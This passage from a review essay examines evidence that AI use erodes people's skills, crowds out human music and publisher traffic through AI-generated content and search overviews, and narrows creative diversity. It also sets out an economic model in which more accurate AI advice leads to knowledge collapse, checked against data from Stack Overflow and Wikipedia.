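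The second trial fixed this by testing everyone on easy fractions at the start, and the gap shrank. Among 585 people, those who had used AI solved 71% of the final problems, against 77% for the others. They also skipped slightly more problems (10% against 7%), but this difference could have been due to chance. The third trial tested reading comprehension in 168 people. Those who had used AI answered 76% of the final questions correctly and skipped 8%, compared with 89% and 1% in the other group.

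The evidence that people did worse after using AI is therefore firmer than the evidence that they gave up more easily. The assistant was accurate, so wrong answers cannot explain these results, though they might explain the results from Turkey. But the people working alone had also just had more practice, so part of the gap may reflect what the AI users missed learning. Participants faced no penalty for skipping, and people might persist longer in an exam or at work. Some may also have been annoyed to lose the assistant halfway through.

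As in the programming study, results varied with how people used AI. In the second trial, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, almost the same as the 77% among people who never had an assistant. They may have done better than those who asked for answers because they were more skilled or motivated from the start, not because asking for hints protected them from the harm. The few who had the assistant but said they ignored it solved 89%, well above the group without one. Ignoring an assistant can hardly have taught them anything, so they probably started out more skilled or motivated.

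When one person puts in less effort, it can affect others. FutureEd describes a 2025 experiment with 193 teachers and more than 2,800 students at a chain of private schools in Turkey. Alp Sungu, who also worked on the mathematics study, thought that teachers were using AI to produce homework and lesson plans with very little input, and that the results were not good enough. If many people put in less effort in this way, they may also produce less of the knowledge that others depend on.

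### How long the effects last

Most of these experiments are too short to show what years of AI use would do. Liu's participants used AI for about ten to fifteen minutes and took the test immediately afterwards. Shen and Tamkin's study took about an hour, and the Turkish students sat each exam at the end of the practice session. The effects could add up over years of daily use, or people could learn to use AI in ways that preserve their skills.

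Evidence about longer periods is limited. Liu and colleagues cite a randomised trial by André Barcaui in which undergraduates who had used AI in their coursework performed worse for some time afterwards. *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which combined the results of many studies, found no significant difference between shorter and longer uses of AI. Duration may still matter, since differences between the studies could have obscured a trend.

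*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which covers the longest period, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025 and looked for signs of AI use in their practice records. Users with stronger signs of AI use improved more slowly, except among those who had taken part in elite competitions. Among newer users who reached one of these competitions, where AI is banned, those whose practice had shifted further towards AI tended to do better.

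Strong programmers may use AI to practise more effectively, while weaker ones may use it to avoid practice. The data cannot establish this, because users chose for themselves whether to practise with AI. Losing interest in programming, for example, might lead someone both to turn to AI and to stop improving. The elite group also leaves out anyone whose reliance on AI kept them from qualifying.

*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) explains why better evidence is scarce. Controlled experiments can measure whether people learn, but only on a small scale. AI companies have records of enormous numbers of conversations, which show what people accomplish with AI but not what they could do without it. The paper claims that nobody is in a good position to find out whether AI is eroding learning across society.

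Few AI researchers seem to study deskilling. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the proceedings of leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found no work on it. They searched titles and abstracts by keyword, so they may have missed some papers, and researchers who study learning often publish in education or psychology journals.

### Which lost skills matter

Sailors with GPS lose little by forgetting how to navigate by the stars, so a study that finds a loss of skill has not yet shown a harm. Much depends on how often the tool is unavailable and what happens then. Let p be the share of occasions on which people have the tool, g the improvement in results when they have it, and l the loss from weaker skills when they don't. People get better results on average if

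p × g > (1 − p) × l.

In colonoscopy, for example, AGA's *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds* reports that detection rates rose by four percentage points at American veterans' hospitals that adopted AI. If that is the gain with AI, and the six-point drop in Poland was a real loss of skill, a hospital would find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than 60% of colonoscopies. The true threshold is probably lower, since the Polish drop may have had other causes.

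However, failures that do little harm on average can occasionally be disastrous. A boat that loses GPS once in ten years may lose it in fog near rocks. Sailors therefore have reason to keep another way of finding their position. A paper chart and a compass might be enough, and are much easier to learn to use than navigation by the stars.

A skill is also more valuable if people need it to notice when the tool is wrong. A navigator who can take a bearing on a lighthouse can notice when the GPS shows the wrong position. Programmers need similar skills to check code written by AI, so it is worrying that Shen and Tamkin found the largest gap in finding errors. Better tools make fewer mistakes, but this also gives people less practice at spotting them.

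Other skills matter because people build on them. Liu and colleagues argue that a student who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even though any phone can do fractions. Very few skills depend on knowing the stars. For the same reason, an adult who learned fractions long ago loses less by using a calculator than a child who is still learning them.

GPS also leaves the user to decide where to go. An assistant that recommends a career or says whether to forgive a friend helps choose the goal as well as how to reach it. Someone who loses the ability to weigh such choices may be unable to tell whether the advice suits them, even if the assistant is reliable on facts. This is much closer to what Sharma and colleagues mean by disempowerment than forgetting how to navigate by the stars is. The experiments on skills have tested fractions, reading, coding and polyp detection, so they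 provide little direct evidence about this kind of judgment.

Whoever runs the GPS satellites could switch them off, but not every sailor needs to know how to navigate without them. It may be enough for some people to keep the skill and be able to teach it, as long as someone pays them to practise. Hospitals could similarly schedule regular days without AI, though doctors would miss more adenomas on those days if the AI does help find them.

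## AI-made music, video and search answers, and what they do to attention

The harms described so far fall mostly on people who use AI themselves, but AI-made songs, videos and search summaries also reach people who never asked for them. This material competes with human work for people's limited time. The evidence suggests that how much attention it takes from human writers and musicians depends more on where it appears than on how much of it there is.

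### Music on Deezer

Deezer, a French music streaming service, has used software since early 2025 to detect songs made entirely by AI. In October 2025 it was receiving over 50,000 of them a day, or 34% of all new tracks (Deezer, 2025). A year later it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and on peak days AI tracks made up more than half of uploads, according to *AI music toggle lets users filter content* by Deezer's Wendel (2026). But these tracks account for only 1–3% of streams.

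Much of that small share involves no human listener. Deezer found that up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Typically, someone uploads songs and programs accounts to play them repeatedly to collect royalties. If 85% of the streams are still fraudulent, people listening to AI songs account for between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

The supply of AI-made music can grow enormously while barely shifting people's attention, because a song costs almost nothing to generate and takes up no listening time if nobody plays it. In July 2026 Deezer said it would start deleting AI tracks that people had used for fraud or that nobody had played for at least six months, as PCWPlus' *A Deezer törölni kezdi a csalásra használt AI-zenéket* reports.

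However, the low share is an imperfect measure of listeners' taste. Deezer keeps the AI songs it detects out of its recommendations and playlists, so listeners mostly have to look for them. AI songs that the software misses count as human, as do songs that musicians made with some help from AI. Deezer also licenses its detector to other companies, which gives it a reason to advertise the problem.

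AI songs may spread further on services that don't limit their reach. In *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026), Deezer reports that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined the service in October 2026 had at least one fully AI-generated track in the libraries they brought with them. One song among hundreds is not much listening, but most of these people probably didn't know they had one, since 74% of streaming users in the accompanying survey thought they had none.

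### Search engines that answer

In 2024 Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries shown on many results pages, usually above the links to other websites. Unlike an AI song on Deezer, an overview gets the best position on a page that people were already going to read.

*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) measured how the overviews affect clicks. Americans who used Google on a desktop computer installed a browser extension. For 396 of them, chosen at random, Google worked as usual. For another 374, the extension removed the overviews and moved the other results up to fill the gap. Over 95% of participants noticed no change or were unsure, so their expectations are unlikely to have affected the results, as they might have in most of the trials on loneliness.

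Together the two groups made about 70,000 searches in two weeks. The table covers only the 42% that triggered an overview or would have triggered one.

| | Overview shown | Overview hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks to other websites per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches without such a click | 72% | 54% |
| Clicks per search, overview at the top | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| Clicks per search, overview lower down | 0.68 | 0.69 |

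Overviews therefore reduced clicks by about 38%, or by 39.8% in a later version of the analysis. They had no effect when they appeared lower on the page, although Google may put them there for different kinds of questions. People didn't make up for the lost clicks by searching more, and they clicked on advertisements as often as before.

Most searches had no overview, so the effect on all searches is smaller. People made about 0.63 clicks in searches without one, which gives

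with overviews: 0.42 × 0.38 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.525 clicks per search

without overviews: 0.42 × 0.61 + 0.58 × 0.63 = 0.622 clicks per search

This is a drop of about 16%. It will grow if Google shows overviews more often.

Publishers report much larger losses. Google Search sent hundreds of publishers 40% fewer visits in July 2026 than a year earlier, according to the web analytics company Chartbeat (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *Publishers test AI search strategies as Google referrals fall 40%*). The American publisher Ziff Davis reported a decline of about 37% (Southern, 2026, *Ziff Davis Says Organic Google Referrals Fell About 37%*). Overviews may appear more often for the questions these sites answer, and some people now ask a chatbot instead of searching. But part of the decline began before the overviews. UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks* reports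 that search traffic to Business Insider fell by 55% in the three years from April 2022.

A fall in visits from search also doesn't mean an equal fall in readers. Chartbeat's figures in Axios' *Small publishers hit hardest by search traffic declines* (2026) show that search referrals fell by 60% over two years for small publishers and 22% for large ones. Total page views across all Chartbeat's publishers fell by only 6% between 2024 and 2025, because more readers came directly or through apps and email, and a fall of that size is within the normal range. Top American news sites did worse. Their visits fell from about 68 million in November 2024 to 47.6 million in August 2026, according to *Link economy breaks as AI reshapes web traffic* (Flynn and Fischer, 2026), though the presidential election in November 2024 exaggerates the decline.

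Some sites may gain from AI search overviews. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026), a study of Wikipedia, contrasts its findings with evidence that overviews increased engagement on the discussion site Reddit.

It is unclear whether AI overviews benefit users. Agarwal and Sen's participants found searching just as easy, and the results just as good, without them. But the questionnaire, given after two weeks, could have missed a few seconds saved on each search, which would add up over billions of searches. Google has argued that the remaining clicks are of higher quality, but Agarwal and Sen found that people stayed no longer on the websites they visited with overviews present than without them. Links inside the overviews produced only about 8% of clicks.

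A third group of 295 people had to use AI Mode, Google's conversational search. Many dropped out or installed other software to get around it. The remaining participants clicked on far fewer websites than the control group, but they were probably the people who liked AI Mode most.

### Feeds of AI-generated video

In September 2025 OpenAI launched Sora, an app for generating short videos and scrolling through other people's. It was the clearest test of whether people want a feed made up entirely of AI video.

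Most people who downloaded OpenAI's Sora app seem to have soon stopped using it. According to figures from the analytics firm SensorTower, reported by the blog RCTV, monthly downloads peaked at 3.33 million in November 2025 and fell to 1.13 million by February 2026. Only 2% of new users were still using the app after seven days, and 1% after 30. The figures reached the blog through an investor, so they deserve some caution. The Decoder cites a Wall Street Journal report of a milder decline, from about a million users to 500,000. OpenAI closed the app on 26 April 2026, according to a notice on its *Sora 2 is here* (2025) page.

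Sora's closure doesn't prove that people dislike AI video, because the app cost about a million dollars a day and OpenAI wanted its computing power for coding and business products. The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* suggests that the company has not given up on the idea. Sacra's *Why Sora failed* (2026) notes that AI videos mostly found their audience on Instagram and TikTok, which have billions of users. Sora's retention shows that few people wanted a separate app for AI video, but it is little evidence of how much AI video they watch when it appears among clips of their friends and favourite comedians.

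### Crowding out

AI-made material crowds out human work when it makes that work harder to find. If a share h of new songs is made by humans, a listener picking at random would try an average of 1/h songs to find one of them, or about two on a peak day at Deezer. But hardly anyone picks at random. People rely on friends, playlists and recommendations, which have always selected from far more music than anyone could hear.

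AI-made songs first burden whoever sorts the uploads, and new musicians. A famous singer's fans will find the new album no matter how many songs come out that day, but a musician with 12 listeners depends on an editor or an algorithm to pick out their songs from the other uploads.

Filters are the main remedy. Deezer said in October 2026 that by the end of the year it would let users remove fully AI-generated music from search results. In its survey the following month, 41% of streaming users said they would like to filter out such music. Among other services, Qobuz runs its own detector, while Spotify relies on labels and distributors to disclose AI use, so a song without an AI credit may still be AI-made (WinBuzzer, *Deezer Opens Free AI Music Detector for Playlists on Rival Platforms*, 2026).

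Filters also make mistakes. Suppose a detector wrongly flags one human song in 1,000. With 90,000 human uploads a day, 90 would lose their place in recommendations, and their makers might never learn why. A service can reduce these errors by flagging only the clearest cases, but it will then let more AI songs through.

### Lower pay for people who make things

AI can reduce creators' income even if the audience prefers their work. In the simplest version of the system that most streaming services use, a musician receives

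payment = royalty pool × (own streams ÷ all streams).

If AI songs take a share of the streams that earn royalties, everyone else loses the same share of the royalty pool. At Deezer, the loss would be at most 3% if the company paid for every AI stream. Deezer doesn't pay for streams it identifies as fraudulent, so the loss could be under half a percent.

That is far below the best-known forecast. A study commissioned by CISAC, which represents authors' and composers' societies, estimated that nearly 25% of creators' revenue could be at risk by 2028, or as much as €4 billion. Losses would reach that level only if AI took a much larger share of listening or replaced other paid work, such as music for advertisements. CISAC's members also have an interest in a high estimate, because they are seeking payment from AI companies.

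The losses to websites are less hypothetical. A reader who gets an answer from an AI overview may never see the page it came from or the page's advertisements. *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) reports that Stereogum, a music publication, blamed overviews for a 70% loss of advertising revenue. The Planet D, a travel blog, closed after its traffic fell by 90%. Researchers and journalists pick out such cases because they are extreme, so these examples don't show what happened to a typical site.

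Britain's competition authority has proposed letting publishers keep their work out of AI overviews. Agarwal and Sen doubt that this would help much, because Google could write the summary from other sources and readers still wouldn't click. They see more promise in making links prominent. Licence fees could replace some income, but a small blog has little power to negotiate, and a fee doesn't bring readers who might subscribe.

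Cheaper tools also let more people make things. Someone who writes lyrics but can't play an instrument can now hear their song. In Deezer's survey, 61% of Brazilians thought AI could be a valuable tool for making music, compared with 35% across all eight countries. Any money that established musicians lose to these newcomers is not necessarily a loss to society.

Audiences' preference for human work also gives artists some protection, but only if audiences know who made what. In *Humans versus AI* (2023), Bellaiche, Shahi and colleagues showed people AI-generated pictures and randomly labelled some as human-made. People liked the pictures labelled as human-made more.

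### Videos generated for a single viewer

A video feed's recommender system chooses from existing clips. A company could instead generate a clip for one viewer, measure how long they watch and adjust the next one. This danger differs from that of a flood of content because it could arise from a single video.

Simply producing more videos brings diminishing returns in how appealing the best one is. Suppose the appeal of videos to a particular viewer follows a bell curve. The best of 1,000 random videos will on average be about 3.2 standard deviations more appealing than a typical one, and the best of a million about 4.9. A thousandfold increase in supply therefore raises the best video's lead over a typical one by only about half. A generator that learned what holds this viewer's attention could do better, because it would not be producing videos at random.

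Existing feeds already hold attention well, which sets a high standard for AI-generated ones. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he became "addicted" to TikTok while researching it for Sora and once scrolled for three hours on a Saturday, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman deleted TikTok because he could not stop scrolling*. Sora didn't test a feed generated for each viewer, because its videos came from other users' prompts. Generating a new video for every viewer would cost far more than showing the same one to a million people, though costs may fall.

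People have reasons to watch what others are watching, such as being able to talk about it at lunch. Tran worries that private conversations with chatbots leave people with fewer experiences in common, and this concern would apply even more strongly to private television. Labels and filters are a weak defence because a viewer may know that a video is AI-made and still be unable to stop watching. Limits on viewing time would address the problem more directly.

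### Doubt about what is real

People are already bad at recognising AI music. In a 2025 survey by Deezer and the polling company Ipsos, 9,000 people heard two AI songs and one human song, and 97% couldn't tell which were which. If people had to classify each song separately, one in eight would get all three right by guessing, so a success rate of 3% suggests that many people assumed the AI songs were human. Someone who calls each song human four times out of five would get all three right about 3% of the time.

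That assumption is becoming less safe, and people may react by doubting everything. A singer with an unusual voice may have to prove that she exists. The stakes are much higher for recordings of politicians or war crimes, because a guilty person can dismiss real evidence as AI-made. Surveys about music cannot measure how often this happens.

In the 2026 survey, 80% of respondents wanted labels on both fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music. Labels would help most if they were complete, because when a service labels only some AI songs, listeners may become more confident that the others are human-made. But if most musicians use AI to clean up recordings, labelling every AI-assisted song will soon put the label on nearly everything, and listeners will learn very little from it. People do distinguish between AI assistance and full generation. In the same survey, 45% found it acceptable for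 their favourite artist to use AI for producing, mixing or mastering, while 54% found it unacceptable for the artist to make a full track with little human involvement.

### Better work that is more alike

AI can also change what people create themselves. The best-known experiment is reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024). About 300 people wrote very short stories. Some worked alone, while others could ask OpenAI's GPT-4 for one story idea or up to five. Readers who didn't know how the stories had been written rated those by writers with access to five ideas about 8% more novel and 9% more useful than those by people who worked alone. The usefulness rating included how suitable a story was for publication. The least creative writers gained most. But stories by people with AI ideas resembled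 each other more than stories by people working alone did.

Doshi and Hauser compare writers' use of AI to a social dilemma, in which each writer has a reason to use it but readers end up with a narrower range of stories. That narrowing is an externality, so comparing individual writers would miss it.

Later studies support the finding. In *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming* (2025), Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed experiments that asked people for ideas, such as a toy made with a brick and a fan. Working independently, nine people who used ChatGPT named their toy "Build-a-Breeze Castle". In *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel combined 28 studies and found that people with AI produced work that was 0.27 standard deviations more creative than the work of people without it, but their ideas were 0.86 standard deviations less diverse.

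The way developers train models may partly explain why AI help can make people's writing more alike. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2024) found that essays became more similar when people wrote with a model that its developer had adjusted using human feedback, but not when they used one that had only learned to predict text. Rewarding the replies that most people like may steer a model towards a few safe answers.

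There are two reasons to be less worried. First, participants in these experiments usually had the same task and the same model, whereas real writers start with different subjects and can ask the model for something unusual. Second, if AI allows many more people to write, the total range of stories could grow even as any two stories become more similar on average. Laboratory experiments can't settle this, because it depends on who starts writing and what they choose to write about.

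### What is known about attention span

The figures on uploads, clicks and downloads do not measure how long people can concentrate. Someone who reads a search summary instead of opening three websites may be saving their concentration for something else.

The claim that attention spans have collapsed often relies on research by the psychologist Gloria Mark, who recorded how long people stayed on one screen before switching. In *Attention Span* (2023), she reports that the average fell from about two and a half minutes in 2004 to about 47 seconds in recent years. These figures measure how long people habitually stay on a screen, not how long they can concentrate. Someone who checks their messages every minute at work may still be able to read a novel for two hours on holiday.

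*Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2024) combined results from more than 20,000 people who took the same concentration test between 1990 and 2021. Adults' performance improved moderately over that time, and children's showed no clear decline. The test takes only a few minutes, so it might miss a loss of patience for longer tasks.

Short videos are more worrying. *Feeds, feelings, and focus* (Nguyen, Walters and colleagues, 2025), a review of 71 studies, found that people who watched more of them tended to do worse on measures of attention, with a correlation of about −0.38. This could be because people who find it hard to concentrate may be drawn to short videos. The review covers short videos in general, so it cannot show whether AI-made ones are worse for attention than human-made ones.

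## A model in which better AI advice destroys shared knowledge

When a programmer solves a problem with a chatbot, the answer usually stays in a private conversation. If enough people stop working problems out where others can see, a society could lose knowledge even while each person gets better answers. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) built an economic model of this risk in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. In their model, under certain conditions, more accurate AI advice eventually reduces a society's general knowledge to nothing, which they call knowledge collapse.

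### Two kinds of knowledge

The paper's main example is investing. An investor needs general knowledge, such as how bonds and shares work and how economies are doing. They also need context-specific knowledge about themselves, such as when they will need the money, how much risk they can bear and whether their salary tends to fall when markets do. The two kinds of knowledge are complements, meaning each is worth more when combined with the other. Knowing that you will need your savings in three years doesn't help much if you don't know that shares can lose half their value in that time.

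People often acquire general knowledge and knowledge of their own situation at the same time. Someone who takes a finance course to plan for retirement learns how bonds work while finding out what they want from their own savings. Some of what they learn then reaches other people through conversation, questions and written advice. This wider benefit is an externality, because the learner does all the work but receives almost none of it. Similarly, a software engineer who tracks down a rare bug gains mainly by fixing their own system, while a public explanation of the fix mostly helps strangers.

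People are motivated to learn by what they find out about their own situation, and AI advice replaces that part of learning. If an AI agent can choose a suitable portfolio for an investor, the investor has less reason to take a course on investing and will add less to what everyone knows.

### A simple illustration

The following example is an illustration, not the authors' model. Let K be the stock of general knowledge, A the accuracy of AI advice and e the effort people put into learning. Each round,

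next K = 0.8K + 0.3e, where e = K − A, kept between 0 and 1.

In the model, a fifth of the shared knowledge goes out of date every round, and people's effort replaces some of it. People try harder when there is more knowledge to build on, and less hard when AI advice is more accurate.

Suppose K starts at 1. If A is 0.2, effort is 0.8 and knowledge rises to 1.04, then keeps growing until it levels off at 1.5. If A is 0.4, effort is 0.6 and knowledge falls to 0.98. People then make less effort because there is less knowledge, and knowledge falls further. After 15 rounds nobody makes any effort, and knowledge declines toward zero.

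Knowledge grows when K is above a tipping point of 3A and shrinks when K is below it. With A at 0.4 the tipping point is 1.2, so a society that started with more knowledge than that would have avoided collapse. With A at 0.6 the tipping point would be 1.8, but even full effort can sustain a stock of only 1.5, so knowledge collapses wherever it starts.

### How the model works

The illustration simply assumes how effort responds to AI. In the model itself, people choose their effort by weighing its costs and benefits.

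In each period, everyone tries to predict two numbers. One is the same for everyone and stands for general knowledge. It drifts at random between periods, with variance Σ², because new diseases and financial products appear. The other describes the person's own situation and is redrawn each period. A prediction succeeds if it falls within one unit of the truth.

The quality of people's information is its precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. Let X be the precision of what everyone knows about the common number, and Y the precision of what one person knows about their own. G(X) is the chance of a successful prediction at precision X, which is 68% at precision 1 and 95% at precision 4. The person's expected payoff, apart from a constant, is

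U = ΔG·G(X) + ΔX·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α.

Here ΔG is the value of predicting the common number correctly, and ΔX is the extra value of also predicting one's own number correctly. Predicting only one's own number has no value. This represents a doctor who sees a patient's symptoms but doesn't know how the disease works. The last term is the burden of effort, and because α is greater than 1, each additional hour is more burdensome than the one before.

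A person learns about their own situation from effort and from AI:

Y = 1/σ² + λ_I·e + τ_A.

The first term is what they know without trying, λ_I is how much they learn from a unit of effort, and τ_A is the precision of the AI's advice. They increase their effort until the benefit of a little more equals its cost:

ΔX·G(X)·λ_I·g(Y) = e^(α−1),

where g(Y) is how much a little more precision improves the chance of success. More general knowledge raises G(X), and so raises effort. Better AI advice raises Y, which lowers g(Y) because extra precision helps less when a prediction is already good, and so lowers effort. Nobody considers what their effort adds to X, because one person among so many cannot noticeably change it.

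General knowledge then moves according to

1/X_next = 1/(X + λ_G·I·e) + Σ²,

where I is the number of people who pool what they learn and λ_G is how much a unit of effort contributes. Suppose X is 1 and Σ² is 0.5. If this period's effort adds 1, the stock stays at 1. If AI advice halves that effort, the stock falls to 0.86, and if effort stops, it falls to 0.67.

In this model, the accuracy of the AI's advice doesn't change as general knowledge declines, but the advice loses its value because people no longer know enough to use it.

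### When knowledge collapses

A steady state is a level of knowledge that reproduces itself from one period to the next. Zero knowledge is always a steady state, since nobody learns when there is nothing to build on. Whether a society drifts to zero depends on whether its elasticity of effort is above or below 4. This elasticity is the percentage by which effort falls when its benefit falls by 1%, and in the model it equals 1/(α − 1).

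If the elasticity is below 4, any society that starts with some general knowledge ends up at the same positive level. More accurate AI lowers that level, which approaches zero only as the advice becomes perfect. If the elasticity is above 4, general knowledge falls to zero in a society that starts below a tipping point, as in the illustration. As long as AI accuracy is below a threshold, a society that starts above the tipping point settles at a high level of knowledge. More accurate AI lowers that high level and raises the tipping point until the two meet at the threshold. Beyond the threshold, knowledge collapses wherever the society starts, so a small improvement in AI can cause a very large loss.

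An elasticity of 4 is high, since halving the benefit of effort would then cut effort by 94%. Acemoglu and colleagues do not estimate the real figure, and Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, call it the pivotal unknown. The elasticity probably varies a great deal between fields. Doctors have to complete years of training however good their software is, while an amateur investor can stop reading about bonds at any time.

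The result about welfare does not require such a high elasticity. As AI advice becomes more accurate, long-run welfare may rise at first but eventually falls, because better advice brings diminishing returns while the loss of general knowledge hurts more as that knowledge becomes scarce. The model therefore implies that there is a best level of accuracy. Kallel and El Louadi point out that people on social media turned this into a claim that greater accuracy is always worse.

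That level can be close to the collapse threshold, which would leave a government aiming for it little room for error. When very many people pool their knowledge, the best accuracy approaches 1/α of the threshold. Collapse requires α to be below 1.25, so the best accuracy is then more than 80% of the threshold.

*Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) describes a model by Baumann and colleagues with a different structure, in which people choose between their own effort and generative AI whose benefit declines with use. In this model, too, welfare can fall below its pre-AI level.

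### Pooling knowledge and blurring advice

In the model, welfare always rises when people pool what they learn more effectively, for example through open archives, professional networks and good search engines. Each person's effort becomes more useful to others, and the larger stock of shared knowledge encourages everyone to learn more.

However, the protection grows slowly. For very large communities, the collapse threshold rises with the logarithm of the number of people, at a rate of 2(α − 1). If α is 1.2, raising the threshold from precision 1 to precision 4 would take roughly 1,800 times as many people. In an extension, Acemoglu and colleagues consider AI that helps with the pooling. With the same α, general knowledge would still eventually vanish unless each unit of AI precision multiplied the effective size of the community by about 12.

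Their other remedy is garbling, which means deliberately adding random errors to AI advice so that people have more reason to learn. If the added noise has precision κ, users receive advice with precision

1/(1/τ_A + 1/κ).

Adding noise as precise as the advice therefore halves the advice's precision. The best policy in the model is to ban personalised AI advice completely until general knowledge is safely above the tipping point, then permanently cap the advice's accuracy. In the illustration with A at 0.4, a three-round ban would raise K from 1 to 1.24, just past the tipping point of 1.2, and knowledge would keep growing after the ban ended.

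The MIT Stone Center's summary for policymakers, *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), presents both phases as generally necessary, but in the paper, a society whose stock of knowledge is still high can skip the moratorium.

The case for garbling depends on judging policies by average welfare over an infinite future, as Acemoglu and colleagues do. This measure gives no weight to harm during a moratorium of any finite length, such as worse diagnoses for patients. A regulator would also have to know the tipping point and the best level of accuracy, and nobody has measured either. Kallel and El Louadi consider the policy politically infeasible and favour better pooling of validated human knowledge, which would be worth having even if the model is wrong.

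### Evidence from Stack Overflow

The trials of students and programmers described earlier fit the model's first step, in which people learn less when AI does the work. For the effect on shared knowledge, Acemoglu and colleagues cite research on Stack Overflow, a public website where programmers ask and answer questions.

del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*, compared Stack Overflow with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less. Two were Russian and Chinese programming sites, whose users had no official access to ChatGPT. The others covered advanced mathematics, at which ChatGPT was then poor. In the six months after ChatGPT's release, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% relative to the other sites, and the gap had reached 25% by the end. The true effect was probably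 larger, since some people in Russia and China used ChatGPT anyway. For questions alone the average drop was about 10%, and the evidence was weaker.

The decline since then has been nearly total. *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports 969 new questions in September 2026, down from 109,120 in November 2022, when ChatGPT came out. AI's share of this decline is harder to estimate, because good chatbots became available in Russia and China and got better at mathematics, which left researchers without unaffected sites for comparison.

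The number of questions on Stack Overflow had already nearly halved from its 2014 peak by the time ChatGPT was released. Many programmers blame unfriendly moderators. PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) cites research in which 49% of 968 posts by new users met obstacles such as closure, no response or unexplained negative scores. But the site received more than 1.3 million questions in 2022 despite that reputation, so moderation alone is unlikely to explain a 99% drop over the next four years.

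Losing questions would matter less if they were mostly repetitive. *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate the difficulty of 54,600 questions about the programming language Python. Before ChatGPT, 33% were basic and 15% advanced. Three years later, 7% were basic and 54% advanced. But the total fell so much that, if these shares held across the whole site, the number of advanced questions also fell, from about 16,000 a month to about 2,200.

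The first months after ChatGPT's release looked better. Knowledge at Wharton's *Will LLMs Replace Coders?* describes a study by Neha Sharma and Simin Li, which found that questions on existing topics fell by 13.4% in that period, while novel ones rose by 3.9%, or about 1,672 a month. The study counted a question as novel if its topic labels had never appeared together before. By September 2026, the entire site was receiving fewer than 1,672 questions a month.

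Some of this knowledge may have moved elsewhere. Kallel and El Louadi suggest that programmers could be recording the same reasoning in private chats and company wikis. A Stack Overflow executive quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) argues that critics confuse a change in how people access knowledge with its disappearance. The archive also remains, with roughly 24 million questions and 36 million answers. But private chats don't help a stranger who runs into the same bug next year, and old answers become less useful as software changes.

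No one has shown that programmers as a group now know less or write worse software as a result. The figures also don't test whether a smaller stock of shared knowledge makes people less willing to learn, which is the feedback that collapse depends on.

### Evidence from Wikipedia

The evidence from Wikipedia is weaker. Acemoglu and Ozdaglar co-wrote *Wikipedia Contributions in the Wake of ChatGPT* (Lyu, Siderius and colleagues, 2025), which examined 2,206 popular, recently created articles. The team had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, write an article on each topic. They compared Wikipedia articles that resembled the AI version with those that did not, reasoning that ChatGPT could more easily replace the similar ones.

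After ChatGPT's release, views of the similar articles in the six months after their creation fell by about 29,000 a month relative to the dissimilar ones. Edits fell by about seven a month relative to the dissimilar articles, but this difference was not significant at the 5% level and was close to zero for older articles. Both gaps arose mainly because activity rose on the dissimilar articles, while the similar ones changed little. Acemoglu and colleagues overstate what the study found about producing when they write that people are reading and producing less on topics that ChatGPT covers well.

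*Exploring the Impact of ChatGPT on Wikipedia Engagement* (2024) compared six Wikipedia language editions from countries where ChatGPT was available with six from countries where it was not. It found no significant drop in reading or editing, although growth may have been slower where people had ChatGPT. PPC Land reports that Wikipedia's human traffic later fell 8% in a year, but that figure concerns readers rather than editors. *The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (2026) describes mixed effects on participation, because AI makes it easier for newcomers to start editing but also raises the standard others expect of them.

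Wikipedia may have held up better than Stack Overflow because people contribute to it for different reasons. A programmer usually posts a question on Stack Overflow to solve a problem of their own, and a chatbot can now solve it. People rarely write Wikipedia articles because they need the information themselves.

### People who teach and check for a living

That difference supports the best-known objection to the model. Everyone in the model is identical, lives for one period and learns only for private benefit. The humanities scholar Hollis Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, argues that this leaves out the people who preserve knowledge. Robbins draws on the anthropologist Kristen Hawkes, who studied how women past childbearing age help feed and raise their descendants. Similarly, older experts teach, write textbooks and correct mistakes because they care about their students or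 their reputation, or because it is their job, and AI advice does not remove those reasons.

Robbins is right that zero is no longer a steady state if such people add even a little general knowledge each period, but the amount they add still matters. In the illustration with A at 0.4 and K at 1, an extra 0.05 each round makes knowledge grow. With an extra 0.01, knowledge falls until it settles at 0.05, which for the society would be hardly different from zero.

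Experts may also depend on everyone else more than Robbins suggests. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the most frequent contributors to Stack Overflow posted about 15% less after ChatGPT's release, and that experienced users cut back more on answers than on questions. They suggest that answering brought less recognition once fewer people were reading. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) reports a University of Auckland study of 24,304 contributors, in which those with the highest reputations were disproportionately likely to leave. These contributors were volunteers, though, and a professor who is paid to teach may keep going without an online audience. In the longer term, a generation that learns less will also produce fewer experts.

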